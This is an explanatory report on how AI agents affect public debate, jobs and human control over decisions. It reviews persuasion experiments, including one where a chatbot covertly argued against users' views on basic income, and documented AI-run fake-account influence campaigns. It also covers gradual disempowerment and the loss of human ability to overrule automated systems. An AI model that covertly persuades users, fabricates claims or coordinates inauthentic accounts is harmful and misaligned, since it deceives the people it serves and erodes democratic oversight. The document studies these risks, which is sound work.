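A valid proof may still be of no interest to anyone. An agent could prove a million statements about the sums of particular numbers, and all of them would pass an automated check. Automated checking might give reviewers more papers to rank, because fewer would be rejected for errors.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once. Aaronson wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that some came with Lean proofs but that people had understood almost none of them. One was the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, could not read the paper without AI. Gasarch reports that Fortnow then asked Claude for a clearer version and got one. Even with clear explanations, a conference still has to decide which results deserve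 a talk.

Törnberg suggests judging soundness and importance separately. A journal could publish every sound result and use importance only to decide what to show readers first. That would suit work that computers can check, because publishing one more paper online costs little. Readers would still have limited time, so whoever controlled the ranking would have a lot of influence.

Fairness is harder to automate because people disagree about what it requires. A program could confirm that a benefits office paid everyone who earns less than the legal limit. It couldn't settle whether the limit is fair, or whether to excuse a parent who missed the deadline because a child was in the hospital. The parent may also want a person to explain the decision and answer for it, the accountability that Hartzog and Silbey want to protect.

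Officials could still use automated checks for the parts of a case that have clear answers. If they spend a quarter of their time confirming incomes and dates, automating that work would let the same staff decide a third more cases. That wouldn't be enough to keep up with the 50% rise in filings in the court example.

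## What agents change in public debate

Fabricated letters can mislead a regulator about what the public wants, and agents could similarly mislead the public about its own views. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar think agents could add to the pressures democracies already face, but could also help citizens find information, deliberate and organize. They look for features of agents that make a particular harm or benefit more likely, and don't predict whether the harms or the benefits will be larger.

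AI agents could add to four existing pressures on democracy. Workers who lose their jobs to agents may turn to leaders who promise easy answers and attack democratic freedoms. In online debate, an agent could defend a false claim with arguments and sources, whereas older bots were often easy to recognize. If people use most digital services through an agent, the company behind it gains power over them. Elected leaders who use legal means to dismantle checks on their power could also use agents to search surveillance data for opponents.

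An agent could help someone prepare for a vote, warn them about manipulation, or do the tedious work of organizing a campaign with neighbors.

### Why elections are not the only test

Lazar and Cuéllar judge these effects against democratic values, partly because election results are a poor measure. Many things affect a result, and researchers can rarely isolate the effect of one. When a tool gives one party an advantage, rival parties soon adopt it, so the result may look normal even though both sides now campaign differently. A country can also hold elections on schedule while its citizens lose the freedoms that make elections meaningful.

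They care most that citizens can take part in public decisions as well as delegate some of them, and that citizens have the freedoms self-government requires, including the freedom to form their own beliefs. By this standard, an agent can do harm without changing any votes. For example, a tenant who sends an agent to a town meeting can still have their interests represented to the council, but doesn't hear about the neighbors' interests. The simulations described earlier, in which AI delegates matched the results of full turnout, don't measure that loss.

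Lazar and Cuéllar also want voting procedures to stay simple enough for the losing side to understand and challenge. They would let AI support a public discussion but not settle it.

### What one conversation can do

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader, including competitive debaters. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The study compared the change in their ratings with that of people who had chatted about something neutral. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policies and had about eight hours of paid research time.

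| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters coached with the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to the debaters' length and speed, AI did no better than the coached debaters. Persuasion rose with the number of factual claims, whether or not they were true, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. The advantage might be smaller in speech, which the study didn't test.

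AI also raised more money than professional canvassers did. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, while one with a professional canvasser increased it by about 7 pence.

Among people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

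In experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le found that leading models persuade better than standard campaign advertisements (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026). But an advertisement can reach people who would never agree to discuss politics with a chatbot.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion by a chatbot that people used for their own purposes. The 3,160 US voters in the study first spent four weeks getting used to a custom-built chatbot. For the next eight weeks, some used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

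The covert version moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21. The 1-point shift could easily be due to chance, but a more sensitive measure combining three questions detected a small covert effect, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

The 21 points measure how many people crossed from one side to the other, so they can't be compared directly with Hackenburg and colleagues' results. The three-question measure, which allows a closer comparison, shows that the open conversation moved opinion by about 12% of the length of the scale. That is close to the 13 points out of 100 that AI achieved in their study.

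Such conversations were rare in ordinary use. The covert chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject. Rarity explains only part of the weak result, because Velez and colleagues estimate that even among people who received the argument, the effect was only about a fifth as large as that of the open conversation. The covert mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversations.

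Users rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried this would risk losing customers. But a determined company could go further by training its model to persuade. The researchers changed only the chatbot's written instructions and deliberately kept its arguments mild.

### What an agent would add

Both studies tested conversations that researchers had arranged or that users had started. An agent could also choose whom to contact, start the conversation, keep returning to it over months and run many accounts.

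Agents that start conversations would remove the bottleneck that Velez and colleagues found. As an invented example, suppose a campaign's agents message a million voters, 2% of them have a full conversation, and one in ten of those changes sides. The campaign gains 2,000 supporters. If the effect fades as it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, about 300 remain some months later. That could decide a very close election but would make no difference in most, so the response rate and the timing may matter more than the agent's skill.

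Tailoring a message to each person may do little to make it more persuasive. Argyle (2025) reports an experiment in which customized messages were not much more persuasive than one generic message. The experiment didn't test whether an agent could also use personal data to find the people most open to persuasion.

Lazar and Cuéllar worry more about agents that persist in people's lives. They argue that political advertising has disappointed its buyers because it is one-way, whereas people change their beliefs for someone they trust and want to please. Building that trust used to take a person's time. An AI companion could build it with thousands of people at little expense, and a companion that people already trust could later get a new owner who uses it for political purposes.

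The eight-week experiment offers little support for this so far. People who already trusted the chatbot were persuaded somewhat more than those who didn't, but the difference could be chance. The third of participants expected to get the most openings for persuasion had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but were no more persuaded. These results may not apply to close companions or long arguments, because the chatbot helped with tasks such as planning trips and its persuasion came in passing remarks. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated persuasive conversations would sustain or compound the effect.

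Rich campaigns may also have better agents than poor ones. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign had the same agent, its supplier could tilt the debate by deciding which positions the agent will argue for.

### Accounts that imitate public agreement

A large number of accounts acting together can influence people without winning any argument. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in January 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn about groups of AI-controlled accounts that pursue a shared goal. Each account keeps its own identity and memory, and the group varies what it posts, adapts to people's reactions and needs little human oversight.

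People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. Suppose a resident reads 20 comments about closing a local hospital, and 12 support the closure. If one operator's agents wrote ten of those 12, only two of the ten real commenters support it. The resident could reject every argument for closure and still misjudge what the neighbors think. Experiments on one-to-one persuasion don't measure this effect.

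Earlier campaigns of this kind reached few people. Schroeder and colleagues cite research on Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They think AI removes the limits on cost and speed that held back human operators, but that the harms depend largely on whether platforms reward coordinated posting. Exposing a campaign doesn't undo all the damage, since people who know that fake accounts are common may start to dismiss real ones.

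### Campaigns found so far

Several recent campaigns have used AI to run large numbers of accounts, but most seem to have reached few real people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French advertising agency that used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. More than 250 fake accounts promoted them. The agency changed its political line to suit each client, and most of the articles attracted little visible engagement.

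Another operation sold a system for manipulating Malaysian elections, with about 1,000 fake accounts and voter data for all 222 constituencies. Its dashboard recorded millions of views for one official, but Anthropic couldn't verify them. State media reached the largest real audiences. For example, a radio station in the Central African Republic that broadcast Russian propaganda written with Claude already had listeners, unlike the fake accounts.

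OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns from China, including one in which operators posed as ordinary Americans complaining that data centers raised their electricity bills. Most of the posts got little or no response.

Journalists have found domestic campaigns too. The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms* reports that The New York Times counted at least 304 TikTok accounts of AI-generated pro-Trump influencers. Neither the newspaper nor the researchers it consulted found similar left-leaning networks (*Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media*, The New York Times, 2026).

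These cases fall short of the swarms that Schroeder and colleagues describe. People still chose the topics, and the French network was detectable because it published nearly identical articles on different sites within three minutes. AI agents do seem able to coordinate without human direction. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) describes a simulated social network in which they did so, but a simulation can't show how real people would respond.

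The low engagement is only partly reassuring. AI companies often stop a campaign before it can build an audience, and they can't observe one that runs on a downloaded model. Likes and shares also don't count people who only read the posts. Clemson University's *Digital Yard Signs* describes an earlier network, with at least 686 accounts according to DW, that posted only replies to real users. This guaranteed it some readers, although few people liked or reposted its messages. To measure false agreement, researchers would have to ask readers how common they think an opinion is before and after they see such replies.

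### Answers to voters' questions

Chatbots can also mislead voters who ask them questions, for example by repeating foreign propaganda. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that they debunked false stories roughly three-quarters of the time. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that the fair comparison is with search engines, which were never neutral either.

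Velez made a similar point to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), adding that most voters won't spend hours researching at a county clerk's office. A year earlier, Velez would have advised them to search the internet instead of using AI, but AI tools have become more accurate. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that MIT researchers studying chatbots' election answers say it is too early to draw firm conclusions about their bias or accuracy.

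A wrong answer can do more harm when an agent acts on it. If an agent schedules a voter's trip to the polls for the wrong day, the voter may not find out until voting has closed.

### Agents that choose what people see

Social media companies now decide which posts most users see first, and they profit from keeping people on the site. Lazar and Cuéllar suggest that a person's own agent could choose the posts instead. It could gather them from several platforms and rank them by what the person wants to know, or warn of manipulation attempts. Schroeder and colleagues propose a narrower version, an optional "AI shield" that labels posts likely to come from coordinated fake accounts and lets users hide them.

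Even an accurate shield would silence some real people. Suppose 500 of 10,000 posts are fake, and the shield flags 90% of those and 5% of the genuine ones. It would flag 450 fake posts and 475 genuine ones, so more than half of the flagged posts would be genuine. Labelling flagged posts with the reason they were flagged would do less harm than hiding them automatically. Operators of fake accounts could also try to manipulate the shield into approving their propaganda and blocking their opponents.

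Some people might tell their agent to hide everything they disagree with. Lazar and Cuéllar expect few to want this, because fears that personalized feeds would trap people in "filter bubbles" have arguably not come true. But an agent could filter far more thoroughly than a feed, and there is little direct evidence about how people would use one.

The eight-week experiment hints at how much influence the choice of news could have. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the covert chatbot had encountered its message. Velez and colleagues then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Within three weeks, the share had risen to 60%. Users still chose what to discuss, but the suggestions seem to have influenced their choices.

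Bias in a filter may also be harder to notice than bias in a conversation. Velez and colleagues note that outsiders can detect covert persuasion because it has to appear in what the chatbot writes. When an agent leaves out a story, its user sees nothing to question. Auditors could still detect this bias by giving many agents the same day's news and comparing what each one leaves out.

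## Whether jobs and decisions are moving away from people

An agent that chooses someone's news takes over a small decision. Gradual disempowerment would require agents to take over many larger ones. It should be visible as it happens, because demand for human work would fall across the economy, workers would lose bargaining power, and authority would pass to systems that people can't in practice overrule.

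The theory would be less credible if displaced workers found jobs that paid as well, if employment and wages held up as agents improved, or if people kept correcting bad automated decisions. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) points out that Kulveit and colleagues give no probability or timetable, so nobody can refute the theory quickly. They propose tracking AI's share of economic output and its role in major corporate decisions, policy and law, but don't say what level should prompt action.

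### Call centers

Call centers are a good place to look for early effects because much of the work is routine and AI can already do some of it. Global call center employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, an October 2026 analysis by the workforce data company Revelio Labs. Employment has fallen year over year for eight quarters in a row, after no such declines from 2009 until that run began. The decline began in high-income countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots.

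In middle-income countries, call center employment used to rise and fall with other white-collar employment. After ChatGPT's release, it stalled or fell while other white-collar employment kept growing. A general slump is therefore an unlikely cause, but companies may have cut these jobs for reasons other than AI, such as moving customers to ordinary websites.

Only 10.8% of the call center workers who changed jobs in these countries went into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half took other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. These figures leave out people who found no new job.

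Philippine contact center and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million, according to industry figures cited by the economist JC Punongbayan in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). This growth is consistent with the global decline, because the Philippines can gain jobs while other countries lose them, and its total includes more than call centers. Punongbayan adds that hiring might have been stronger without AI.

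Whether AI reduces employment also depends on how much demand grows as costs fall. Punongbayan cites a study in which AI assistance helped customer support workers resolve 15% more issues an hour. A company with the same number of issues would need 13% fewer workers. It would need the same number of workers only if it had 15% more issues to resolve.

### From doing the work to supervising it

People can keep their jobs and still do less of the work themselves. *Humans in the Loop* (2026), an MIT study of more than 20 companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing, found that where companies used generative AI, they increasingly asked professional and technical workers to oversee a process instead of carrying it out. Similarly, Johnston and colleagues found that the heaviest Codex users at OpenAI monitor and review several streams of delegated work.

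Supervising machines can be a good job or a bad one. Nuclear plant operators have demanding, well-paid work, while people who oversee automated factory equipment often earn less. The MIT researchers expect a similar range in offices, with some people investigating difficult problems and others reviewing AI-written text all day.

The study gives some reason to doubt that competition determines how companies use AI. Companies deployed it in very different ways, and employees had a lot of freedom in how they used it. But these were early experiments, and the pressure to copy a more automated rival may grow as agents improve.

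People who move into supervision can keep their authority, as managers do, but that depends on whether they can recognize a mistake and stop it. Most of Anthropic's paid testers failed to do this when they saw a dangerous command.

### Fewer openings for young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on hiring, using US payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Employment at the firms in these records grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It grew by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, so the records show no widespread displacement.

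Between 2022 and 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower in 2026 than if it had kept pace with the others. The gap was 15% in July 2025. It came mostly from companies hiring fewer young people, rather than from more of them leaving. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

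AI is a plausible cause. The gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms or account for remote work and exposure to higher interest rates. The declines are also concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

However, the gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and national surveys show a smaller gap. Education may point to a cause other than AI, or it may be part of how AI affects hiring, if AI is best at the written knowledge people learn in college. The researchers call their results descriptive and don't claim to have measured AI's effect.

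In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent US graduates in the summer of 2026. They compared that summer with previous ones, and recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who hadn't been to college. Including people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one made the unemployment rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate didn't rise significantly either.

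Both studies could be right. If a graduate can't find a programming job and works in a shop instead, employment in an exposed occupation is lower but unemployment is no higher. The graduate may still earn less and miss the experience needed for a senior job. A household survey could also miss a small rise in unemployment.

Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US on white-collar work as a whole. The US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average, while in the wider economy it barely changed. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall.

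Slower hiring can weaken workers' bargaining power even if nobody loses a job. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three US presidents, argues that workers can demand better pay and conditions when they have several job offers. So far, though, the gap between young workers in the payroll records has appeared in employment and not in base pay.

### Labor's share of income

Labor's share of income is the percentage of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. It fell from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7%, a low at the time, in the first quarter of 2026 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). In the second quarter it fell to 52.8% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*).

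AI can't have caused most of that decline. The share started to fall in 2001, according to a speech by the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), and it has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. The data company Haver Analytics, using a slightly different measure, also puts most of the fall before 2022. Using data up to early 2026, it wrote that the further decline many people expect from AI hadn't happened yet. In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), the economist Gregory Daco says that recent productivity gains also predate AI.

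Labor's share can fall while pay rises. If a company's output rises from $100 to $120 and its wage bill from $53 to $60, labor's share falls from 53% to 50%, although workers earn more in total. The fall still matters because the theory is about how much others depend on workers. The actual change so far is small compared with the fall from 60% to 10% in the example of a state that no longer depends on wages.

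### When software makes the decision

Some companies already let AI make decisions as well as give advice. For example, Claude Code has an automated check that can block an agent's action. A mistaken block delays a programmer, which is less serious than someone losing their income because of a mistaken government decision.

Governments let software make decisions about people before AI agents existed. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, averaged people's yearly income to estimate what they had earned in each two-week period. It then told many of them to repay welfare benefits, often without an official checking the case. People could ask the welfare agency for a review and then appeal to a tribunal, which could cancel the debt.

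In 2017 a tribunal member ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The agency neither challenged the ruling nor stopped using the method, so each person still had to appeal separately. Most people got their money back through one political and legal defeat rather than their own appeals. The government conceded a court case in late 2019 and agreed the next year to refund 470,000 debts.

Robodebt used a fixed formula, and ministers could have stopped it at any time, but the people it affected had little practical power to reverse its decisions. Under gradual disempowerment, even ministers would eventually be unable to overrule the system without losing services they no longer knew how to run.

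The number of successful appeals is a poor measure of whether people can correct a system. Suppose an agent refuses 10,000 benefit claims, 100 people appeal and 50 win. Only 0.5% of the refusals are reversed, which could mean that the agent is very accurate or that most wrong refusals are never appealed. If officials reexamine a random sample of the refusals and find that 20% were wrong, then about 2,000 people had valid claims and only 50 of them got a correction.

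### What AI company leaders say

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about how much authority people should give to AI. The dispute began when *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported on a debate over whether people should willingly step aside. It said that some people at Anthropic think sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decisions. According to *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026), Meta's Alexandr Wang warned against a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's Sam Altman warned against losing "agency and control".

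Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He also accused rivals of "vibes-based" positioning (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). The Straits Times notes that Amodei's reply didn't address his own earlier remarks on the subject.

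Castro separates whether machines should govern people from whether people should delegate more work and decisions to them. Wang, Altman and Amodei publicly oppose giving up human control. But their companies sell AI that takes over work and decisions, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that enough delegation would leave people governing in name only. A promise never to let AI govern doesn't address that fear unless it also limits which decisions people delegate.

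### Promises and enforceable rules

Governments have also said that people must stay in control. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement created no inspections or penalties, so neither country can use it to check what the other does.

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits, with some exceptions, decisions that rest solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. When a company relies on the exceptions for contracts or consent, it must let the person contest the decision and have a human intervene. Regulators can fine companies that don't comply.

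A company might try to avoid this rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. In 2023 the EU's highest court made that harder by ruling that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

Even an enforceable rule can't guarantee that the person reviewing a decision pays attention. Armstrong and Shah (2026), in the executive summary of *Humans in the Loop*, suggest that employers plant errors to test their staff and reward those who notice the errors. Regulators could require the same test for officials who approve an agent's decisions, and publish how many planted errors the officials catch.

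### How far the predicted changes have gone

Demand for human work has weakened in call centers and in some entry-level jobs, but not across the economy. The evidence on workers' bargaining power is mixed, because labor's share of income is at a record low but began falling long before generative AI. Companies have moved people from doing work to supervising it. None of this evidence shows that a government or large company has lost the ability to overrule its AI.

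It also doesn't show that people who lose work to AI then lose political influence. Without that link, the theory is only a forecast about jobs. Researchers could test the link by comparing regions that lost many call center or entry-level jobs with similar regions that didn't. If the theory is right, governments should gradually become less responsive to people in the regions that lost jobs, even where their right to vote hasn't changed.
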